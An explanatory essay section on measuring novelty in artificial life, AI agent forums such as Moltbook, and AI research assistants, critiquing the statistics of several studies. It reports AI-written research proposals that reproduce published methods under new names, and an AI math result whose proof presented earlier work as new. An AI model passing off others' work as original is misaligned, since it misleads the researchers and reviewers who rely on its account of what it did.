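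Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, applied the method to Ecolab, a mathematical model of competing and mutating species. At each step, the model calculates how much every population grows or shrinks. The shadow populations receive the same changes in random order, so a shadow species may get the growth that a stronger competitor earned. The real species then gains activity whenever it is ahead of its shadow:

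activity added = max(0, population − shadow population)

If a species has 60, 70 and 80 individuals at three successive steps and its shadow has 50, 75 and 40, the species gains 10, 0 and 40. Even an average species gains something this way, because the formula counts the steps where it outnumbers its shadow by chance and subtracts nothing when it has fewer individuals.

The method therefore still needs a threshold. Other Ecolab studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. Standish plotted the activity levels in the real system and in the shadow, and set the threshold at 50, where the two curves crossed. Between 10 and 50 the curves were nearly equal, so the old threshold would have counted many species that had survived by luck.

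Bedau's scheme sorts systems into four classes. New activity is the number of components that cross the threshold in a given period, divided by the number of components in the system.

| Class | Number of components | Average activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2: uncreative | Bounded | Grows without limit | None |
| 3: creative within limits | Bounded | Bounded | Positive |
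| 4: creative without limits | Grows without limit | Positive | Positive |

With little mutation, Ecolab was in class 2, because a few stable species survived and kept accumulating activity. With a lot of mutation, it was in class 1, because new species replaced old ones before any of them could build up activity. (The paper's abstract swaps these two labels.) A large amount of random novelty therefore lowers this measure, whereas it raises most distance measures. Intermediate mutation rates put Ecolab in class 3.

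According to Standish, none of the artificial-life models that Bedau had tested reached class 4, but the fossil record did. But growth in the number of species can have an outside cause. Standish estimates that splitting one supercontinent into six continents would by itself multiply the number of species by about 3.5.

### A ranking that reversed

*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) used activity statistics to study a simulated world where patches of matter move around and convert one another's matter. Each patch carries its own rule settings, and the researchers counted each distinct group of settings as a species. They ran three versions of the world five times each, for 500,000 steps per run. The basic version had a fixed amount of matter. The second regularly removed matter and added random new patches. In the third, patches wasted away unless they found food or took matter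 from others.

The version with random arrivals had the highest activity, followed by the one with food and then the basic one. But a species gains activity in proportion to its mass, and total mass was fixed only in the basic version. When the researchers divided activity by total mass, the order reversed.

Dividing by mass is a sensible but imperfect correction, because activity accumulates over a species' whole history. If the divisor is the current mass, a world whose mass has just doubled will look half as active. A ranking that depends this much on the correction is weak evidence about which world produces more novelty.

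Plantec and colleagues did not run a neutral shadow. One of their two measures tries to do without it by counting only increases in a species' share of the total mass:

activity added = total mass × (increase in share)²

Because the formula squares each rise, small drifts add almost nothing. With a total mass of 1,000, one rise from 10 to 20 percent adds 10, while a hundred rises of a tenth of a percentage point add a total of only 0.1. But the formula subtracts nothing for a fall, so a species that swings at random between 10 and 20 percent gains 10 on every upswing without any lasting growth. Comparison with a shadow would show how common such swings are.

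As in Ecolab, more mutation meant less activity. The definition of a species may partly explain this. Even a tiny change to the settings creates a new species whose count starts from zero, whether or not it behaves differently. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest counting clusters of similar settings instead. Packard and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can gather statistics only for the kinds of entity they specified in advance, so an unforeseen kind of invention may never be counted.

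Counting what persists filters out noise without a judge, because a component persists only if something keeps reproducing it, and an accident with no reusable structure rarely gets reproduced. The method fails when how much a component is copied doesn't reflect how useful it is. If the engineer's sorting program did one important job and was then deleted, its activity would be close to zero. A chain letter would have very high activity, and subtracting a neutral shadow would not remove it, because chain letters spread better than chance.

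### A language model that chooses what to learn

Deciding whether something deserves to last takes a judgment of value. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to make this judgment. It addresses the problem that an agent rewarded for learning progress can keep rearranging silverware forever, because each arrangement is a slightly different skill it can learn.

OMNI keeps a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate on each task, and gives the most weight to tasks where the two differ most. A language model then takes a list of the tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practices it.

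OMNI counts both rising and falling success on a task as learning progress, so that the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. This also lets in a little noise. If the agent succeeds at a task half the time by chance, the fast average of its success rate may be 0.55 at one time and 0.45 at another while the slow average stays near 0.50, and both gaps look like learning.

The researchers tested OMNI in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting five pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from simple instructions. The third environment was a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed each task and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done it. These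 are the median numbers of tasks learned over ten runs:

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 percent in the first two environments and 60 percent in the kitchen.

The Crafter result shows that a language model can recognize trivial variations. It did almost as well as an ideal judge that already knew which tasks were interesting, and it also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. But the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as boring, and their prompt included examples of how to choose. They didn't test the model on strange tasks whose value people might disagree about.

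OMNI's lead of 13 to 2 on the kitchen tasks may come more from easier tasks than from more interesting ones. GPT-4 was told what the agent could and could not do, and was asked for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. The other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimizes against it. A task generator trained to produce tasks the model labels interesting might learn to write tasks that only sound interesting. They propose correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary. Their experiments did not test this, because the lists of tasks in Crafter and BabyAI were fixed, and nobody trained GPT-4 to get its kitchen tasks labeled interesting. A system trained that way would probably find weaknesses to exploit, since a small change in the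 prompt easily reversed AI judges' verdicts on research ideas.

### Moltbook and human prompting

In January 2026, Moltbook opened as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

An agent may write such a post for any of four reasons. A person may have told it to, or the platform's instructions may have suggested it. The underlying language model may tend to write that way in any setting. Or the agent may have picked up the idea from other agents, which is what people usually mean by culture.

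People could easily have interfered. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts operating the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent.

Li tried to identify human prompting from the timing of posts. Agents check the forum on a timer, originally set to four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of exactly four hours give 0, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this test and 54.8 percent were human-influenced.

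Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and no theme began with a post from a clearly autonomous account.

An agent can easily fail this test without any human prompting. Suppose it posts with probability p each time it wakes. Its score will be √(1 − p) on average, or 0.71 if it posts half the time, which is too irregular to count as autonomous. Random posting of this kind doesn't explain scores above 1, but a change in the platform's timer can. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that Moltbook shortened the timer to 30 minutes on February 5, during the period Li studied. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours followed by 100 gaps of half an hour would score 1.2.

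Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. By their measure, 99 were irregular, but many typically went less than a minute between actions, which suggests that scripts were running them rather than people typing prompts. Their figures include comments, unlike Li's, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Li checked the method mainly against a shutdown that followed the security breach. The paper says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but its dates imply about 68. Li reports that irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, but also says that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators did. Owners had to reconnect every agent, so either order could reflect which owners noticed first.

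Li also treats a theme's decline after the restart as a sign that people had been promoting it. Hostile posts about humans became about seven times rarer. But the phrase "my human", which the platform's instructions had suggested, became 3.9 times rarer, a bigger decline than for consciousness or Crustafarianism. So a decline does not show that people had been promoting a theme. Li's evidence does not support the idea that these themes began spontaneously, but it does not establish that people started them either.

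The clearest sign of human manipulation came from four accounts that posted 32 percent of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on a single day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One operator with a script could produce this pattern, so the volume of activity on the forum is a poor measure of how many agents were interested in anything.

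### Platform instructions and model habits

Agents on Moltbook regularly download a checklist from the platform and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the checklist and related instruction files, then compared the agents' behavior before and after six changes. When the platform limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. When a new checklist told agents not to post just because it had been a while, daily posts fell by almost half.

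An instruction can also make agents appear to share a preference. About 63 percent of all posts went to a community called "general", the only one named in the platform's code examples.

Some of the effects are less certain because no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison. After the platform banned cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community, the number of such posts there fell by 83 percent. But their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. This implies that the total number of posts fell by about 80 percent, so the ban probably explains little of the decline.

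The behavior that never changed included a flattering tone and similar vocabulary in every community. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to the underlying language models. That is plausible, but an unchanging instruction could also have caused it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving identical instructions to agents built on different models.

### Influence among agents

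In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the agents developed norms and responded to rewards. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and showed a language model the ten posts closest to the center of each group. In 130 communities, the model found a clear norm in at least one group. But the posts at the center of a group are the most alike, so choosing them makes a pattern easier to find. Repeating the procedure after shuffling posts among communities would show how many of these norms are specific to one community.

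Feng and colleagues also describe a real case that resembles a chain letter. Automated commands for a token-trading system called mbc-20 made up 96 percent of the posts in their data on February 9 and 57 percent over the whole month. Without a judgment of value, activity statistics would rank these commands among the forum's most successful posts.

In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, agents complained in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the commands. Feng and colleagues interpret these complaints as agents enforcing norms. But a language model may remark on a feed full of spam even if its community has no norm against it, and the study does not show that the complaints reduced the spam.

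The evidence about rewards lacks a chance baseline. Feng and colleagues identified each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60 percent for agents with the highest total approval scores and about 35 percent for those with low scores. If the most upvoted post were equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected share would be (n − 1)/2n, or 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 45 percent for one with ten. Low-scoring agents may therefore have had lower shares because they posted less. The 60 percent share could arise if early posts attracted more votes.

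An agent's posts also matched its description of itself less closely after its most upvoted post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. But the researchers also found that this similarity declines over an agent's first week anyway. Repeating the comparison around a randomly chosen post would test whether votes contributed to the drop.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, included baselines of this kind. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten, and measured whether each block was closer in meaning to the previous block's highest-scoring posts and further from its lowest-scoring ones. The results were almost identical when they shuffled the scores at random, so they found no sign that agents learned from votes. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it, compared with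 a random post from the same day.

This test could miss a real response to votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54 percent of posts received no upvotes, so the highest- and lowest-scoring posts in a block must often have been tied. The test also covers only what agents wrote, and rewards might still affect how often they post. The test is still better evidence about content than a before-and-after comparison with no baseline.

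The studies all found that agents seldom formed relationships. When one agent commented on another's posts, the other rarely commented back. Estimates of this reciprocity range from 1.1 to 3.3 percent, compared with 22 to 60 percent on the human platforms that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. In 86 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

Agents did react to the posts they read. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 percent of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent on other posts. This is consistent with the baseline tests if agents respond to what they have just read but carry little of it into their next post.

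Li and colleagues tracked sequences of one to five words on the forum, recording the first and last day each appeared. After an early burst, new sequences kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing at fairly steady rates. A random text generator could produce the same pattern. The average meaning of each day's posts barely changed, although individual posts remained varied.

Hintze's system also endlessly produces different outputs with the same overall statistics. A forum like that would not be open-ended under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires later outputs to keep getting harder to predict. But an average over tens of thousands of posts could hide a small group of agents doing something new.

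A neutral shadow could test whether agents pass ideas to one another. The platform could run a second forum with the same models, personalities and instructions, but have its agents read posts from a fixed archive instead of one another's. Humans would have no access to either forum. If an idea repeatedly spread further in the real forum than in the shadow, neither the instructions nor the models' habits could explain the difference.

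## Judging the originality of AI research assistants

The agents on Moltbook seldom had to test what they posted, but AI research assistants can usually test their ideas by analyzing data, running experiments or checking proofs. Passing a test makes an idea more likely to be right, but it doesn't make the idea new or worth having. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) write that the lack of standard measures leaves assessments of creativity in this field "vague and subjective".

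### Searching a dataset for surprises

AutoDiscovery is a system that searches a dataset for surprising facts without starting from a question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built it around Bayesian surprise, the shift in an observer's beliefs, with a language model as the observer. The system handles each hypothesis in four steps:

1. It asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers, k₁.
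2. It writes and runs a program that tests the hypothesis on the data.
3. It shows the model the results, asks n more times and counts the "true" answers again, k₂.
4. It turns the counts into two probability distributions and measures how far the second is from the first.

The distributions are Beta distributions, which describe beliefs about an unknown probability. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) treats every probability as equally likely. The system starts there and adds 1 to a for each "true" and 1 to b for each "false":

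before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Suppose the model answers "true" in two of ten samples before the analysis and nine of ten after it. Its belief distribution shifts from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(12, 10), which raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.55 and gives a Bayesian surprise of 3.5 bits. The system counts a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, so it counts this one.

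Because the first ten answers stay in the total, the rule can ignore a large change of mind and count a small one:

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | No |
| 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Yes |

The rule can also count noise as surprise. If a model answered by tossing a fair coin both before and after seeing the results, ten samples would produce a "surprise" 39 percent of the time, even though the results had no effect on its answers. Many more samples would lower that only to 25 percent. Models are rarely so evenly split, and such accidents are less common when the model leans strongly one way. Asking the second set of questions without showing the results would reveal how many surprises come from sampling alone.

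To decide what to test next, AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. It compares branches by the score:

s(H)/N(H) + C × √(2 log N(parent) / N(H))

Here s(H) is the number of surprises in the branch that starts at hypothesis H, N is the number of visits, and C controls how much the system explores. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 25 visits. A branch with eight surprises in 20 visits scores 0.97, and one with a single surprise in five visits scores 1.33, so the system extends the less explored branch. The formula counts every surprise as one point, regardless of its size in bits.

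Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance, with up to 500 hypotheses for each dataset. It found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than the other search methods and came first on 17 of the datasets. Since all the methods used the same definition of surprise, these results show that the tree search is good at finding whatever meets that definition.

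To test this definition, the researchers had three people with graduate training in science or engineering judge each of more than 500 hypotheses. These annotators agreed that 67 percent of AutoDiscovery's surprises were surprising. When the researchers instead rewarded the search for finding hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the share was only 11 to 21 percent. Annotators who knew the subject well were surprised about as often as those who didn't.

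However, the annotators rated the hypotheses from all four searches as about equally interesting and equally useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. One would also expect these ratings if AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were more surprising but no more valuable.

### Surprises that earlier results already implied

AutoDiscovery elicits the model's initial belief about a hypothesis without telling it what the system has already found. Suppose the system finds that older fish in a lake carry more parasites, which the model did not predict. The model will probably not predict that fish above the median age carry more parasites either, so the system can count nearly the same fact as a second surprise.

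Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its first opinion. They also changed the definition of surprise. The model now chose among five answers, scored from 0 ("definitely false") to 1 ("definitely true"), and a surprise was a change of at least 0.3 in the average score. This rule counts a change from 0 to 0.9 but ignores one from 0.4 to 0.6, and with enough samples, random answers would almost never trigger it.

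In five subject areas, the original method produced an average of 85.1 surprises per 200 tests. Showing the model the earlier results removed a net 31.8 of them, or just over 37 percent, which the researchers call spurious. About 53 percent of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16 percent of the original number appeared because the earlier results sometimes moved the model's opinion in the wrong direction.

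Experts in neuroscience and social science gave somewhat lower estimates. They saw the five most similar earlier results for each hypothesis and judged them informative for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience (30 percent) and eight of 32 in social science (25 percent). An informative result need not imply the next one, so the share that was fully predictable may be lower still. However, the experts saw only five earlier results, while the model saw 25.

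Changing how the system picked its next hypothesis helped it find more surprises that survived this check, but rewarding the search only for such surprises did not. The researchers discarded near-duplicates, skipped hypotheses on which earlier results had already moved the model's opinion by more than 0.2, and chose the remaining candidate least similar to past ones. With 500 tests, this produced about 41 more of these surprises than the original search, a gain of 31 percent. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain.

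Each filter catches something the others miss. The negation of an earlier hypothesis may be very different in meaning from most of what the system has tested, but the earlier result already shows whether it is true. A duplicate of an unsurprising hypothesis wouldn't change the model's opinion, so only the duplicate check would remove it.

### Why a search for surprise finds false results

An expert can be as surprised by a false result as by a true one. In the first AutoDiscovery study, two annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98 percent valid and correctly programmed. But such an experiment can still produce a false result by chance.

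How often it does so among positive results depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Let π be that share, let the power be the chance that a test detects a true effect, and let α be the chance that it reports an effect that doesn't exist. Then:

share of positive results that are true = (power × π) / [power × π + α × (1 − π)]

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, tests with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate will detect 80 of the true ones and wrongly confirm 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64 percent of the positive results will be true. If only ten of the 1,000 are true, the same tests will detect eight of them and wrongly confirm about 50 false ones, so only 14 percent of the positive results will be true.

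A reward for surprise pushes the search toward the second case. If the model's judgments are better than chance, the hypotheses it rates unlikely are true less often than those it rates likely, and a positive result is surprising only if the model had rated the hypothesis unlikely. The search then makes this worse by testing more hypotheses near each surprising result, whether or not that result was real.

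Surprising negative results have a similar problem. More of AutoDiscovery's surprises moved the model from belief to disbelief than the other way. Suppose the model believes 100 hypotheses, 90 of which are true. With 80 percent power, the tests would wrongly reject 18 of the true ones by chance and correctly reject about 9.5 of the 10 false ones, so about 65 percent of the surprising rejections would be wrong.

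The usual protection is to repeat the test on data that the system has not used. If the second test has the same power and error rate, and its errors are independent of the first, the results improve greatly:

| Hypotheses that are true | Positive results that are true, one test | After a second positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% |

This protection has drawbacks. Even with 80 percent power in each half of a divided dataset, which requires a lot of data, only 64 percent of the true effects pass both tests. A second test also can't remove a bias that affects all the data. For example, if a survey missed everyone without a telephone, those people are missing from both halves.

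A search that rewards surprise does not reward running the second test, because a result that confirms an earlier one is no longer surprising. The filters in the 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues would discard many replications as duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting with stronger or conflicting evidence. Replication therefore needs resources separate from those used for the search.

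*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) proposes a different safeguard for systems that test one hypothesis after another. A method called LORD sets the threshold for each new test according to when the system last made a discovery, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen limit. The paper's software prevents any test from running without updating the record of discoveries. It also isolates the validation data, because a language model that writes its own analysis code may accidentally train on them. Training on those data would make chance patterns look like strong evidence, and neither LORD nor a second test on the same data could correct the error.

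### Copied ideas

A result can pass all of these tests and still be old. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. Thirty-six were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the other 14 were documents that other researchers had published to showcase their systems.

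The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant a large part of the method came from two or three papers. Only two documents received a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed copying in 12 documents, or 24 percent. The share rises to 36 percent when it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

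One of the showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", estimated a language model's confidence with a method that matched one Lin and colleagues had published in 2023. Lin and colleagues agreed that the methods matched. The proposal renamed the parts, for example calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match, but they were scoring novelty and feasibility and had not been asked to look for a source.

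Telling experts to presume copying probably raised their scores, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The study also had no human proposals for comparison. Experts with the same instructions would find borrowed methods in some human proposals too, so the 24 percent doesn't show that AI systems copy more than people do, though it does show that a large share of these documents was less original than it looked. Whether the model remembered the methods or arrived at them independently doesn't affect their novelty.

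Software was much worse than the experts at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. When they gave a language model both the proposal and its source, it recognized the copying 89 percent of the time. When the model had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69 percent for GPT-4o. The research search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 proposals the researchers tried. Every test item was a copy, so these figures don't measure how often a checker would wrongly flag an original proposal.

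The hard part is finding the right paper. The system that wrote the proposals already searched for similar papers, but that search removed only about 1 percent of its ideas.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Experts had rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones in an earlier study that compared written proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether those ideas led to better research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from a human expert or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

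| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. They also ended up slightly lower on each, but with 19 human and 24 AI ideas, none of these final differences was statistically significant. Some become significant if each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate data point, but chance differences in how a paper turned out affect all four or five of its reviews, so comparing ideas is safer.

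The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because reviewers could now see whether the method worked. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the researchers carrying out the ideas could change details of the experiments but not the central method, so the ideas were as new as before. Perhaps a full paper made familiar parts easier to recognize, or perhaps disappointing results led reviewers to mark the paper down on everything, in which case the second novelty score is no purer a measure of novelty than the first.

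Selection may also have inflated the first scores. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the system generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates to leave around 200, and had a language model pick the strongest in a tournament. If the model and the human reviewers both overrate ideas that sound impressive on paper, the tournament would have favored those ideas, and experiments would then have exposed their weaknesses. The human ideas didn't go through a tournament like this, which could be why their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed.

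Scores given before the work were mostly weakly correlated with scores given after it, and for the AI ideas, excitement before and after had a moderately negative correlation. Such ratings would give a team little useful information for choosing which ideas to fund. The study used a 2024 model, so its averages are weak evidence of how good current systems' ideas are, but untested ideas are hard to judge whichever system produces them.

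### Novelty and performance in machine-learning research

Researchers can compare novelty with results much faster in machine learning, because an agent can run an experiment and get a score within hours. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They used Boden's distinction between what is new to its creator and what is new to everyone. They compared each of an agent's attempts with its earlier attempts in the same run to judge the first kind of novelty, and with hundreds or thousands of public human solutions to judge the second.

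Three trained annotators rated how different 300 attempts were from those before them, from 0 for a routine adjustment to 4 for a transformation of the approach. The researchers then checked which automatic measures ranked the attempts similarly:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Distance in meaning to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Distance to the average of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
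| Share of entirely new concepts | 0.51 |
| Average distance to all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a similarity graph | −0.33 |

The AI judge performed well here, even with parts of its prompt removed. The correlation fell only to between 0.68 and 0.71, whereas small changes of wording had reversed other AI judges' verdicts on research ideas. Its task was also easier, because it was given all the earlier attempts and had to decide only whether the latest one took a different approach, so it didn't need to search the literature.

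The ratings do not validate the second measure, novelty compared with all human solutions. For this measure, a program found the human solutions most similar to each solution being scored, and GPT-5 rated the difference from 0 to 4. The agent based on GPT-5 averaged 1.42, and human gold medalists averaged 0.74. As a check, the researchers scored solutions written for a different competition, such as a program for images entered in a contest about tables. These entries were useless, but they had the highest average novelty score, 2.39.

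Bhushan and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the agents' novelty was genuine because it fell well below that of the irrelevant solutions. This check shows only that the agents' solutions had more in common with human work than programs for the wrong task did. Irrelevant solutions score highest on the measure, so an agent could also reach 1.42 by adding pointless complications to an ordinary solution.

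Only 21 percent of the GPT-5 agent's runs performed well enough for a medal, and the researchers infer that agents fail to turn novelty into results. But they included only human solutions that had won medals, while counting all of the agent's runs. Comparing the agent with ordinary participants, or only its medal-winning runs with human medalists, would be fairer. Comparing successive attempts within a run gives better evidence. When an attempt was more novel than the one before, performance was no more likely to improve, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.06.

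*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more promising measure. Six models each made 100 changes to a program that trains a small language model, trying to improve it. The system kept a change only if it improved the result. The researchers counted novelty in two ways. Raising the learning rate from 0.010 to 0.011 counts as new in the first way if no earlier change in that run set it to 0.011, and in the second way only if no earlier change altered only the learning rate.

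By the first count, 84 to 96 percent of the changes were new, and this share correlated only weakly (0.27) with how much a model improved the program. By the second count, 22 to 48 percent were new, and the correlation was 0.79. Changes that were new by the second count made up 37 percent of the total and produced 63 percent of the improvement. The share of changes that the system kept correlated negatively with improvement (−0.63), which is possible because a model can collect many tiny gains and no large one.

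The pattern makes sense, since a program can generate new decimal values forever, but trying a different part of the system requires some idea of what else might matter. However, the correlation of 0.79 is based on only six models and has a p-value of 0.063. Zhao and colleagues tested four measures. If none were related to improvement and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 23 percent. Timing could also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of change. Most models tried new parts early, when the program was at its worst and easiest to improve, and later returned to parts they had already adjusted. The researchers did not test whether making a model explore more widely would improve its results.

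### Correct, new and important

In most sciences, doubts about whether a result is true get mixed up with doubts about whether it is original or matters. These doubts are easier to separate in mathematics, where a mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. If the check succeeds, the statement is true, but the check doesn't show whether the result is original or important.

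In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by its model Astra, each on a long-standing open problem. The company said there had been no progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that mathematicians soon found earlier work behind two of the most exciting results. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Its proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. Miller called this research misconduct.

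The other result answered a question about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It showed that at least one group is not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a particular way. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI later corrected its statement about the lack of progress.

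Both theorems were new, but important parts of their proofs were not. The statement, the method and the combination of methods therefore need separate judgments of originality. Thom's verdict is compatible with the complaint about credit, because a new combination of known ideas can be a real discovery. Identifying the new parts required knowledge of the literature, and rechecking the logic would not have helped.

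A literature search can't find unpublished work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) describes such a case. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its system had proved that the smooth motion of a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, and released the proof in Lean. The result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on related questions for about a year, using several AI models and building on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says they had a first computer-checked proof on August 22. OpenAI says it started on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems.

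Even a rumor that a problem has been solved helps a team decide where to focus its effort. Judging how independent the second discovery was would require dated records of what each side knew, and the two sides disagree about their private conversations. That month, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage the field.

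A result can be new and correct without being important. The mathematician Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems at will, for example by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of π. A correct answer would be new but would probably reveal nothing else. Tao compares good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. AI systems could use up the worthwhile problems and leave infinitely many worthless ones.

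djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026. That number alone doesn't show how many of the problems were important. People who already have an impressive result in hand can easily find reasons to call it important, so it helps to rank the problems before anyone solves them. One way is to order them by the number of papers that mention each one, then count how many of the top 100 someone has solved. Such a list also guards against the selection effect. A company that announces ten solved problems has chosen which results to show, whereas a count from a fixed list also shows how many problems nobody has solved.

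The number of times a problem is mentioned measures its fame, which only roughly matches its importance. This count favors old problems and large fields, and it should include only mentions from before the solution, since a celebrated proof attracts many more. Other lists rely on judgment. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians helped sort into tiers of significance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs, and a problem keeps its original rank after someone solves it. ProofAtlas warns that neighboring ranks are uncertain and that the ranking isn't an expert consensus.

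None of these lists can include a question that nobody has asked. When an AI system poses a new question and answers it, a computer can check the proof and specialists can search for earlier versions, but the question's importance may become clear only when other mathematicians find a use for it.

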